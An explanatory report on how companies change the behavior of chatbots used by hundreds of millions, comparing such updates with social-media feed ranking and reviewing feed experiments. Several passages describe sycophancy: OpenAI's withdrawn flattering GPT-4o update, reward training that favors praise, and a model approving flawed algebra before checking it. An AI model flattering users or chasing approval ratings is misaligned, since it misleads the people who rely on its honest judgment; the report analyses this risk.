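# Governing small behavioral updates to AI models used by billions

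## What is a small behavioral update?

A behavioral update changes how an AI model already in public use responds to people, including its tone, its warmth, the length of its answers, and how readily it disagrees. Updates meant mainly to add new abilities, such as better mathematics, are not included. Companies that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini routinely make behavioral updates, and one update can reach hundreds of millions of people.

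Such a change can look slight. Suppose someone pastes a two-page cover letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is too long. Before the update, the chatbot answers, "Yes, it is too long. Most employers want one page. Cut the second page and open with the paragraph about your work at the clinic." After the update, it answers, "I can tell how much care went into this! It is too long, though, since most employers want one page. I'd cut the second page and open with the paragraph about your work at the clinic. You've got this!"

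Both answers give the same verdict, reason and advice, and differ only in tone. If the newer answer had called the letter "a little long, but a joy to read", more than the tone would have changed, because the applicant might well have sent both pages. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Warmth is easy to separate from sycophancy in an invented example, but it is much harder to do so consistently across millions of real conversations.

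The applicant didn't ask for either manner. Each was the default at the time, meaning the behavior or setting a user gets without choosing anything. Users can change the default, for instance by writing custom instructions, but a company still has to pick one for everyone who doesn't. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to the model then behind ChatGPT. In its April 2025 note on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that a single default could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users.

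### How a company changes a model's behavior

A company could make the change in the cover-letter example in several ways, which differ in how quickly they take effect and how predictable the results are. The comparisons that follow are mostly inferred from how the methods work, not measured.

The quickest way to make a small behavioral update is to edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company gives the model before the user's first message. An engineer adds a line such as "be encouraging", and new conversations start with the new text, perhaps within hours. Restoring the old text undoes the change just as fast. The direction of the effect is fairly predictable, but its extent is harder to predict because the same line applies to a question about a recipe, a request for code and a message from someone in mourning. The company can easily test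 the change by running the same few thousand questions with both versions of the prompt and comparing the answers.

Post-training is slower. It takes place after the model has acquired its general abilities from a very large body of text. The company supplies example answers, scores the answers that the model produces, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. A round probably takes weeks, including testing. One release tends to combine many separate adjustments, and the combination can behave in ways that none of them did alone. Nothing confines the effects to the cases the company had in mind, so training on gentle replies to sad messages may also soften the replies to questions about tax. Reversing an update can be much quicker than making it if the company has kept the earlier model ready to run.

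Within post-training, a company can also change the reward signals, the scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI has described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users in this way. A new reward signal affects users only after the company trains a model on it and releases that model, so it acts no faster than other post-training. Its effects are probably the hardest of these methods' to predict, because training favors whatever raises the score, which may include habits that nobody wanted. For example, if people tend to give a thumbs-up to praise, putting more weight on thumbs-up ratings leads to more praise.

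Memory and personalization work differently again. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* distinguishes personality, meaning human-like traits such as friendliness or skepticism, from personalization, meaning features that adapt to one user's preferences, history or context. The think tank expects this distinction to blur as companies tailor a chatbot's personality to the person using it.

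Personalization alone can substantially change a model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, includes two answers to the question "What new tea place should I try?" The older model took into account that the user lived in San Francisco and listed well-known shops. The newer one drew on past chats, started from the tea house the user already visited often, and recommended places to suit that taste. Such an update can immediately change answers for people with a long chat history and hardly affect newcomers. It is also hard to inspect centrally because its effects differ for each person. OpenAI introduced a display of the memories and past chats behind a personalized answer, but warned that it may not show every factor.

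Finally, a company can replace the default model outright. The switch is fast and changes everything at once, including tone, length, accuracy and use of memory. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI began moving all ChatGPT users from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. Paying users could go back to the old model for three months. The stronger personalization went first to two paid plans, Plus and Pro, and a reduced form began reaching the free plan on June 9. Google later made a similar change. From October 9, free Gemini accounts kept only the Flash-Lite model and lost access to two others, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

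The definition at the start of this section is harder to apply when a company replaces one model with another, because capability and behavior can change together. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in fields like medicine and law, which is a gain in capability. The same release also changed the model's behavior, with a more natural conversational tone, tighter answers, and fewer needless follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis. A user who felt that ChatGPT had changed in May could not easily have told which kind of change was responsible.

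A model's capability and behavior can change separately within a single release. In one of the company's demonstrations, a user submits some algebra containing an error and asks whether it looks okay. The old model opens with "Yes - this is clean and correct", then finds a problem and wrongly concludes that no solution exists. The new model identifies the actual mistake and solves the equation, but it also opens with "Yes - this is correct." In this example, the mathematics improved, but the model still approved the work before checking it.

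### Why compare a chatbot with a social media feed?

There is little direct evidence on how a change of tone affects a whole population, but social media companies have been adjusting a different default for much longer: the ranking algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. In a common design, it estimates how likely the user is to react to each available post in each of several ways, multiplies each estimate by a weight for that kind of reaction, and adds up the results.

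In an invented example, the software puts the chance of a click at 10% for post A and 6% for post B, and the chance of a comment at 1% for A and 2% for B. With a weight of 1 on clicks and 3 on comments, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.12, so A appears first. If an engineer raises the weight on comments from 3 to 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.16, so B appears first. Changing that one number may slightly alter every feed the software ranks, even though nobody has written, deleted or banned anything.

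Clicks and comments are forms of engagement, or measured use, which also includes replies, time spent and days on which a person returns. Companies commonly choose between versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. In the cover-letter case, a company might give the plain answers to one group and the warm answers to another, then count thumbs-up ratings and return visits, but it could not tell from those counts whether anyone shortened the letter.

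Companies set both a feed's ranking and a chatbot's tone centrally, as defaults for people who mostly did not ask for them. Both change often, and companies tune both partly on users' reactions. OpenAI attributed the flattering behavior it withdrew in April 2025 to too much focus on short-term feedback, a problem that people who have worked on feeds would recognize.

Chatbots differ from social media feeds in ways that limit how far the social media findings apply to them. A ranking algorithm selects from what other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the text itself and addresses it to one person. A new weight in a ranking formula can take effect the next time someone opens the app, but a new reward signal changes a chatbot only through training. When a feed begins to favor comments, people can learn to write posts that provoke them, so the content shifts after release. The nearest equivalent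 for a chatbot is the model's own adjustment to the reward signal, which happens during training, before release. In principle, that gives a chatbot company a better chance of catching the problem early.

In May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier, or roughly one every ten weeks. That count leaves out any smaller updates. A year later, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, it gave a commercial reason for continuing to make updates, which was that hundreds of millions of people used the default model daily or almost daily, so "small improvements make a big difference." Small mistakes also have a large effect when that many people use the model.

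### How many people get the default?

ChatGPT has the largest published audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September 29, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, repeated the figure on November 2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). That is 2.4 times the number OpenAI gave when it withdrew the flattering update. Rijo reported more than one billion monthly users for the Gemini app, based on the October results of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

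A weekly user count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who opens an app once a month always appears in the monthly figure but usually not in the weekly one. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, published by The News in Data, presents the companies' figures alongside estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, which applied one method to every app it covered.

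| Chatbot | Company's latest figure | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion weekly, September 2026 | 1.1 billion monthly |
| Gemini (Google) | over 1 billion monthly, October 2026 | 662 million monthly |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | no figure given |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million monthly, March 2026 | no figure given |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | 245 million monthly |

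Three services reach a billion users by their owners' counts, but only ChatGPT does so weekly, and only ChatGPT passes a billion on the outside estimate. For Gemini, Sensor Tower's number was about a quarter below the 900 million Google announced the same month. Meta's figure is old, and Meta AI sits inside apps, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, that people already had open for other reasons.

Even the ChatGPT number may count some people more than once. Radar Digital, in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, pointed to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. Under the method in that footnote, a person with two accounts can count twice, and so can someone who visits without logging in from both a phone and a laptop. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable estimate of the number of distinct people. A company's users also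 do not all share one default, because free and paying customers often get different models and some people have changed their settings. It is safer to say that a single update to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people, with a billion as a reasonable upper range.

Social media remains larger. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's apps, including Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Some of them only send messages and never look at a ranked feed.

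### Small to make, small to notice, small in effect

People call an update "small" in three senses, and an update can be small in one sense but not the others.

An update can be small in the sense that it takes the company little work, such as adding a sentence to a system prompt. But the amount of work is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. A one-sentence instruction to answer only in questions would change every reply, and users would soon complain. Months of retraining can produce a model that few people could tell from the old one.

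An update can be small in the sense that users would not notice it. Changes to a chatbot can be hard to notice because each person ordinarily sees only one version at a time, and its answers vary anyway. Suppose a chatbot pointed out the flaw in a bad plan 30% of the time before an update and 25% of the time after it. For every 100 bad plans, five more people would get a pleasant reply and go ahead, with no other answer to compare it with. If the company had removed all the emojis instead, many users would have noticed the same day.

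An update is small in effect if it makes little difference to what people believe, feel, decide or do. The missing emojis are presumably small in this sense, though they are easy to notice. One of the five missing warnings might have mattered a great deal to somebody about to put their savings into the plan, even though the change is nearly invisible. Subtle changes need not be harmful. Most probably matter to no one, and an update that raised the number of warnings from 25 to 30 would be just as hard to notice.

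Before releasing an update, a company knows how much work went into it and can estimate how noticeable the change is by showing testers old and new answers side by side. The effect on people is much harder to learn because it shows up in their lives rather than in the answers, and a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer.

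## How can an effect too small to see in one person matter across a billion?

Suppose a company measured what an update does to people's lives by giving a distress questionnaire to users of the old and new versions, and found that the new version raised the average score by 0.03 standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. If it is 10 points on this questionnaire, the update added 0.3 points. Nobody could see that in one person, whose score probably changes more than that from one day to the next. If one user of each version is picked at random, the user of the new version will be more distressed 50.8% of the time. A six-month experiment on feed ranking, described in the next section, found an effect of 0.03 SD, so this figure is realistic.

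### A small shift in the average

Suppose that distress follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the company worries most about people more than 3 standard deviations (SD) above the average. Before the update, 0.135% of users are past that line. The update raises everyone's distress by 0.03 SD, so anyone who was more than 2.97 SD above the average is now past the line. That is 0.149% of users. Among a billion users, the number past the line rises from 1.35 million to 1.49 million, an increase of about 140,000 people, or 10%.

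A tiny shift has this effect because the bell curve falls steeply at its edges, so there are many people just short of a distant line compared with the number already past it. The further out the line is, the larger the proportional rise in people past it, but the fewer people are involved.

| Line | Beyond it before, per billion | After a shift of 0.03 SD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 22.8 million | 24.4 million | 1.7 million (7%) |
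| 3 SD | 1.35 million | 1.49 million | 139,000 (10%) |
| 4 SD | 31,700 | 35,900 | 4,300 (13%) |

These numbers assume a bell curve, but real outcomes often have more people at the extremes. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, 0.72% of people are already beyond 3 SD before the shift. The same shift raises that share by only 4%, but that is still about 310,000 more people per billion. A company could check which curve fits its own data better, but it would have the least data in the extreme tail.

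The calculation also applies the same push to everyone, which is harder to believe. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to a constantly validating chatbot (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In the extreme case where the whole effect falls on 5% of people, the average still rises by 0.03 SD, but each of them moves by 0.6 SD. Even if they began no more distressed than anyone else, about 340,000 more people per billion would cross the 3 SD line. If they began 1 SD worse off than everyone else, it would be 2.9 million. Assuming an equal push can also make the estimate too high, because if people near the line hardly use the chatbot, the average can rise without anyone else crossing it.

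A company that looked only at the average could miss all of this. Suppose the vulnerable 5% move up by 0.6 SD, while everyone else moves down by just over 0.03 SD because most of them find the new manner mildly soothing. The average does not change, but about 215,000 more people per billion end up beyond the line.

In the simplest version, each of the 140,000 people moved from just below the line to just above it, no further than anyone else moved. If the line is only a convention for reading a questionnaire, nobody has suffered a large harm. The count matters if crossing the line leads to something like a hospital admission or a decision to stop taking medication.

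### One more user in ten thousand

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number at 560,000.

If an update raised the share to 0.08%, the number would rise by 80,000 to 640,000. That is one more user in every 10,000, so someone who knew a few hundred ChatGPT users would almost certainly see no difference. With this autumn's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rise would be 120,000 people, assuming the 2025 share still applies.

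OpenAI did not estimate how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people have psychotic or manic episodes whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI noted that such symptoms occur in every society. Because ChatGPT has 800 million users, many people will be using it when they have an episode. Estimating what ChatGPT adds would require knowing how many of the same people would have shown signs without it, which a count of conversations does not show.

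The estimate also depends on how OpenAI measures it. The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will produce about ten false alarms for every real case. Similarly, if OpenAI's system began to flag one more healthy user in 10,000, the share would rise from 0.07% to 0.08% with no change in anyone's health. The company warned that, for reasons like this, later figures may not be comparable with these. The count also misses people who are ill but write nothing that shows it.

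The 80,000 is only an illustration of what a small change in a rate would amount to, not evidence that any update has caused one. The best evidence that a slight change to what people see on a screen can produce extra events in the world comes from an older experiment on Facebook, which had a comparison group and counted a definite outcome.

### The Facebook voting experiment

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message at the top of their News Feeds encouraging them to vote. The message linked to local polling places, included an "I Voted" button and showed up to six profile pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 randomly chosen users got the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 got no message (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence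 and political mobilization*).

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with the faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, or about four extra voters per thousand. People who saw the message without the faces voted at the same rate as those who saw no message. A few small pictures made the difference, but the experiment cannot show whether people responded to their friends or just paid more attention to a message with faces.

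Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, explains the calculation. It multiplies the number of people who got the message and had a matching voting record by the effect, then divides by 0.40, because the states that supplied usable records had about 40% of the country's registered voters. For 2010 that is roughly 6.2 million × 0.0039 ÷ 0.40, or 60,000. This method assumes that the message had no effect on users without a matching record. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* instead applied the effect of 0.39 percentage points to all 61 million users and got 238,000 votes. Both estimates use the same measured effect, but they differ fourfold because of different assumptions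 about people whose votes nobody had checked.

Bond and colleagues attributed most of the extra votes to the influence of close friends. They counted the most active fifth of friendships on the site as "close", which gave the average user about ten close friends. For each close friend who got the message, a person was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Across the network, this added about 280,000 votes, for a total increase of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting.

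The 280,000 is much less secure than the 60,000. By their own account, the researchers chose the cut-off for a close friend arbitrarily. There is also a problem with how they judged whether the friend effect could be chance. They used a computer to reassign the messages at random, over and over, and looked at how large a friend effect turned up by accident. That procedure is valid if the message does nothing to the person who receives it, but the study had just found that it does something. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, calculated that a test of this kind, which should give a false alarm 5% of the time, can give one as often as 20% of the time in simple cases. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, also criticized the 2010 analysis, and judged that the 2012 study had corrected it. (Dean Eckles is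 an author of both critiques and of the 2012 study.)

In 2012, turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to get the messages and 73.91% among users who got none. The difference of 0.17 points could have been chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40). After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, Jones and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). They estimated that the messages added about 90,000 votes directly and about 180,000 through friends. Each close friend added 0.10 points, less than half the earlier figure, even though narrowing "close" to the top tenth of friendships might have been expected to raise it. Messages of this kind usually have less effect in presidential elections, so the two results may be compatible. It seems fair to accept a direct effect of a few votes per thousand people and to treat the estimate for friends as rough.

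James Fowler, who led the 2010 study, told Scientific American that behaviors other than voting would not necessarily respond in the same way. The experiment shows that an effect too small to see in one person can be real and add up across many people, but its results can't be used to estimate how much a chatbot's tone affects people.

### Why a shared default does not average out

People influence one another all the time without moving the average much, because they push in different directions. Suppose a billion people take their problems to a billion different friends, some too gentle and some too blunt. Half of the friends, at random, raise a person's distress by 0.03 SD, and the other half lower it by the same amount. Average distress doesn't change, and the number of people more than 3 SD above it rises by only about 6,000. If all billion people instead consult one chatbot that raises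 everyone's distress by 0.03 SD, the number above that same level rises by 140,000.

Yes-or-no decisions work the same way. If a billion people each flip a fair coin, the number of heads will usually be within about 32,000 of 500 million. If each coin instead has a 50.1% chance of landing heads, the flips will produce about a million extra heads, far more than luck could explain. Real friends are less independent than coins, and chatbot users do not all share one default. Several popular chatbots with different manners would restore some of the cancelling, unless their makers copied one another.

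The push also has to last, which depends on people leaving the default alone. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared uptake of an option when people had to opt out of it with uptake when they had to opt in. Making the option the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a well-known case in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

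People may stay with a default because they take it as a recommendation from whoever set it, because they don't want to make the effort of changing it, or because they think of it as what they already have and judge any alternative by what they would lose. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score each study on these points. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no clear difference, perhaps because few of the studies varied it much. Attachment to the status quo could work against a chatbot update, since someone who has used the chatbot for a year may well regard its old manner as normal.

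The results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. Across four experiments and a pooled analysis, *The Limits of Defaults* found that a default helped when people had to decide quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. People are therefore probably more likely to keep a default tone, because few deliberate about it.

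However, the meta-analysis covers research up to May 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and compares two ways of presenting a choice. Chatbot users usually face no such choice. The 27 points are the gap between those two ways of presenting it, so a company cannot use them to estimate what share of a billion users would keep a new tone.

### When multiplying misleads

If an update makes a billion people read for one extra second, it takes about 32 years of human time in total, and hardly anyone would call that a harm. Multiplying by a billion makes almost any number look large, including the benefits of an update and the downsides of not releasing it.

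Looking at the rate helps somewhat. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% means that in a town with 100,000 users, 80 people show signs of an emergency in a given week instead of 70. That 14% increase in something serious would matter to a doctor there, whatever the global total. The one-second example looks trivial at any scale. The voting result is in between. Bond and colleagues pointed out that George W. Bush won Florida, and the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But extra votes change a result only if they favor one side in a close race, and public records show only whether people voted, not whom they chose.

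Tiny effects may also be noise. The statistician Andrew Gelman told National Geographic that the per-friend effects, some as small as a hundredth of a percentage point, sounded "like zero to me". He found it plausible that a weak message changes behavior slightly, but warned that people who search a dataset for small effects can find many results that might not replicate. Multiplying a small effect across a large population also multiplies the uncertainty. The direct effect in 2010 could plausibly have been from 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, so the 60,000 votes could have been as few as 9,000 or as many as 110,000.

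At this scale, a small flaw in an experiment can cause an error as large as the effect. In 2012, Facebook's phone app sent an election notification only to some users in the group that got the banner. Some logged in only because of the notification, so the users who logged in were no longer comparable between groups. Jones and colleagues noticed the problem because the groups differed in age. They instead analyzed everyone with a matching record, whether or not the person had logged in.

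The total effect also depends on how long it lasts. Nobody can take back a vote after Election Day, but a rise in distress might fade within a week as people get used to a new tone, or it might build up over months. The product changes too. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, called a 2020 experiment on Meta's feeds "already historical" by the time it came out in 2023, because the platforms had changed so much.

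Benefits should be multiplied in the same way as harms. If a warmer tone led one more user in 10,000 to see a doctor they would otherwise have avoided, that would also be 80,000 people. They would mostly be different people from those who were harmed, so whether the benefit makes up for the harm is partly an ethical question and can't be settled by subtracting one total from the other.

### What a company would need to know first

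Suppose that a month after an update, OpenAI's estimate had risen from 0.07% to 0.08%. Before reporting that the update had affected 80,000 people, the company would need to compare its users with a randomly chosen group that had stayed on the old version during the same weeks, because a news event or an influx of new users could also have raised the share. The groups would have to be very large, for reasons explained in a later section. The company would also need to rule out a change in what people disclose. People may tell a warm chatbot about frightening thoughts they would have kept from a curt one, which would raise the share even if nobody had become more ill.

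Estimating the total effect from a test would require knowing who was tested. A result from paying subscribers in the United States might not hold for free users in India, and multiplying it by every user would repeat National Geographic's mistake. The estimate would also need to specify what is being counted. The 560,000 figure is the number of people in one week. The total over a year could be a little higher or many times higher, depending on whether the same people show signs each week.

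The hardest thing to know is what happens when everyone gets the change. Aronow and colleagues describe an experiment in Kenya in which half the households in certain villages received about $400 in cash. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 worth of goods a month, compared with $188 for their neighbors who got nothing and $217 for households in villages without the program. The recipients' apparent gain was therefore $47 a month when compared with their neighbors, but only $18 when compared with the other villages. Average consumption in the program villages was $211, slightly less than in the villages without it. The neighbors had apparently lost out, and the experiment cannot show what would have happened if every household had received the cash.

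A chatbot update could also have a platform-wide effect, one that appears only when everyone gets the change and people adapt to one another. An update that improves cover letters might help the few applicants who get it during a test win interviews. But once every applicant has it, employers still have the same number of interviews to give.

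## What did experiments on feed ranking find?

Since 2020, several research teams have given randomly chosen social media users a different feed and measured what changed. Most of the experiments ran in the United States around an election, and the researchers asked mainly about politics. The outcome they measured most often was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

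### Taking Facebook's algorithm away

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved some consenting users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part from October through December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

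People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less abuse, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet over the three months, Guess and colleagues could not detect a difference in affective polarization, opinions on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Some of these changes in content might inflame people and others might calm them, so their effects may have partly cancelled out.

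In another experiment, the researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by a research center at the University of North Carolina, reports that people saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Their polarization and political attitudes did not change significantly. People who sum up the Meta experiments as having found no effect can easily overlook the loss of knowledge.

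Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry about echo chambers. They found that the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from the other side. They then recruited 23,377 volunteers and, for a random subset, ranked everything from like-minded sources lower in the feed for three months. They reduced this content as much as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

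People partly compensated for seeing fewer like-minded posts by engaging with a larger share of those they still saw. The replacement posts came mostly from sources on neither side, and posts from political opponents increased only slightly. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims. One possible reason is that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

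The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each attitude. That is precise for survey research, but it does not rule out an effect of 0.03 SD, which could still matter across the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports an experiment that removed political ads instead of reranking posts. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom had the ads removed for the six weeks before the election. This had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

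All four experiments took something away from people who already had accounts and had mostly used the ordinary feed for a long time. Nyhan and colleagues did this partly for ethical reasons, since adding like-minded posts might have made somebody more extreme. The choice is reasonable, but it means the Meta experiments show what happens when exposure stops, not when it starts.

### Was the comparison feed a normal one?

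In September 2024, *Science* published a challenge to the chronological-feed experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the control group was therefore using an altered algorithm, which Guess and colleagues had not accounted for.

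The objection matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. If the emergency measures were keeping such content out of the control group's feeds, readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, said in comments published by University College Dublin that companies can limit misinformation by changing their algorithms but may have no financial incentive to do so.

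The original authors responded in an eLetter, a short comment that Science publishes online. Courthouse News reported that it appeared alongside the critique and an editorial by the journal's editor-in-chief.

The random assignment is still valid despite the critics' point. Both groups were studied over the same weeks, so the experiment compares a chronological feed with the feed Facebook was running at the time. It cannot show how a chronological feed compares with the one Facebook runs in an ordinary month. The same doubt applies less directly to the null result on attitudes, because nobody knows whether a control feed with more false claims would have changed anyone's opinions.

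Meta's role is a further concern because the company funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, as University College Dublin noted. Nyhan and colleagues, who worked under the same collaboration, write that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, that Meta could not block publication, and that the academics took no payment. These safeguards would not stop a company from changing its algorithm partway through a study. Independent experiments have the same problem, since a platform can change its ranking at any time without the researchers noticing.

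### Switching on is not the reverse of switching off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, and did not need the company's cooperation. In 2023, anyone on X could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they were using, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 on the chronological one.

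Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of views about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and affective polarization did not change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

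Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not reverse the algorithm's effect. Their index differed by 0.017 SD from that of people who kept the algorithm, and the difference was, if anything, still in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other part, and its margin of error was about 0.04 SD in either direction, so a full reversal of 0.12 SD would have been detectable.

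Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. Political activists appeared 27% more often and news organizations 58% less often. People who switched to the algorithm began following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

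A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. If someone follows ten activists that the algorithm recommended, the activists' posts will still appear after that person switches to the chronological feed. The experiment measured this effect by checking the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, even though they were not using those feeds. They contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed.

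This could reconcile the X result with the Meta ones. Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with the algorithm, which had presumably influenced which pages and groups they joined. When Guess and colleagues gave them a chronological feed, it drew on those same pages and groups. So three months without the algorithm might not change anyone's politics, even if years with it had. People who leave Facebook altogether lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people left did find some political effects. In 2018, leaving reduced political polarization. In 2020, it reduced support for Trump, as measured by self-reported votes, though not by enough to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

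The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. The researchers assigned people's new feeds at random, but not the feeds they started with. Anyone using the chronological feed in 2023 had actively chosen it. These people were slightly older, more often college-educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, but they could not do the same for personality. Someone who likes to control their own feed may react differently to losing that control.

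The explanation based on followed accounts is plausible, and there is direct evidence for it on X. On Facebook it is an inference, because nobody has published an experiment that switched the algorithm on for people who had never had it. The two companies' algorithms may also push users in different directions, and the size of the effect was measured only on X, during one summer.

Gauthier and colleagues also measured well-being, which is closer to the usual worry about chatbots than politics is. Switching the algorithm on lowered it by 0.033 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. With 1,206 people in that half of the experiment, this result is consistent with both no effect and an effect of the size discussed in the previous section.

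### Moving only some of the posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left most of the feed unchanged. Their browser extension intercepted a person's X feed as it loaded, and a language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

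The team recorded each person's feed for three days without changing it and then intervened for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day to some feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

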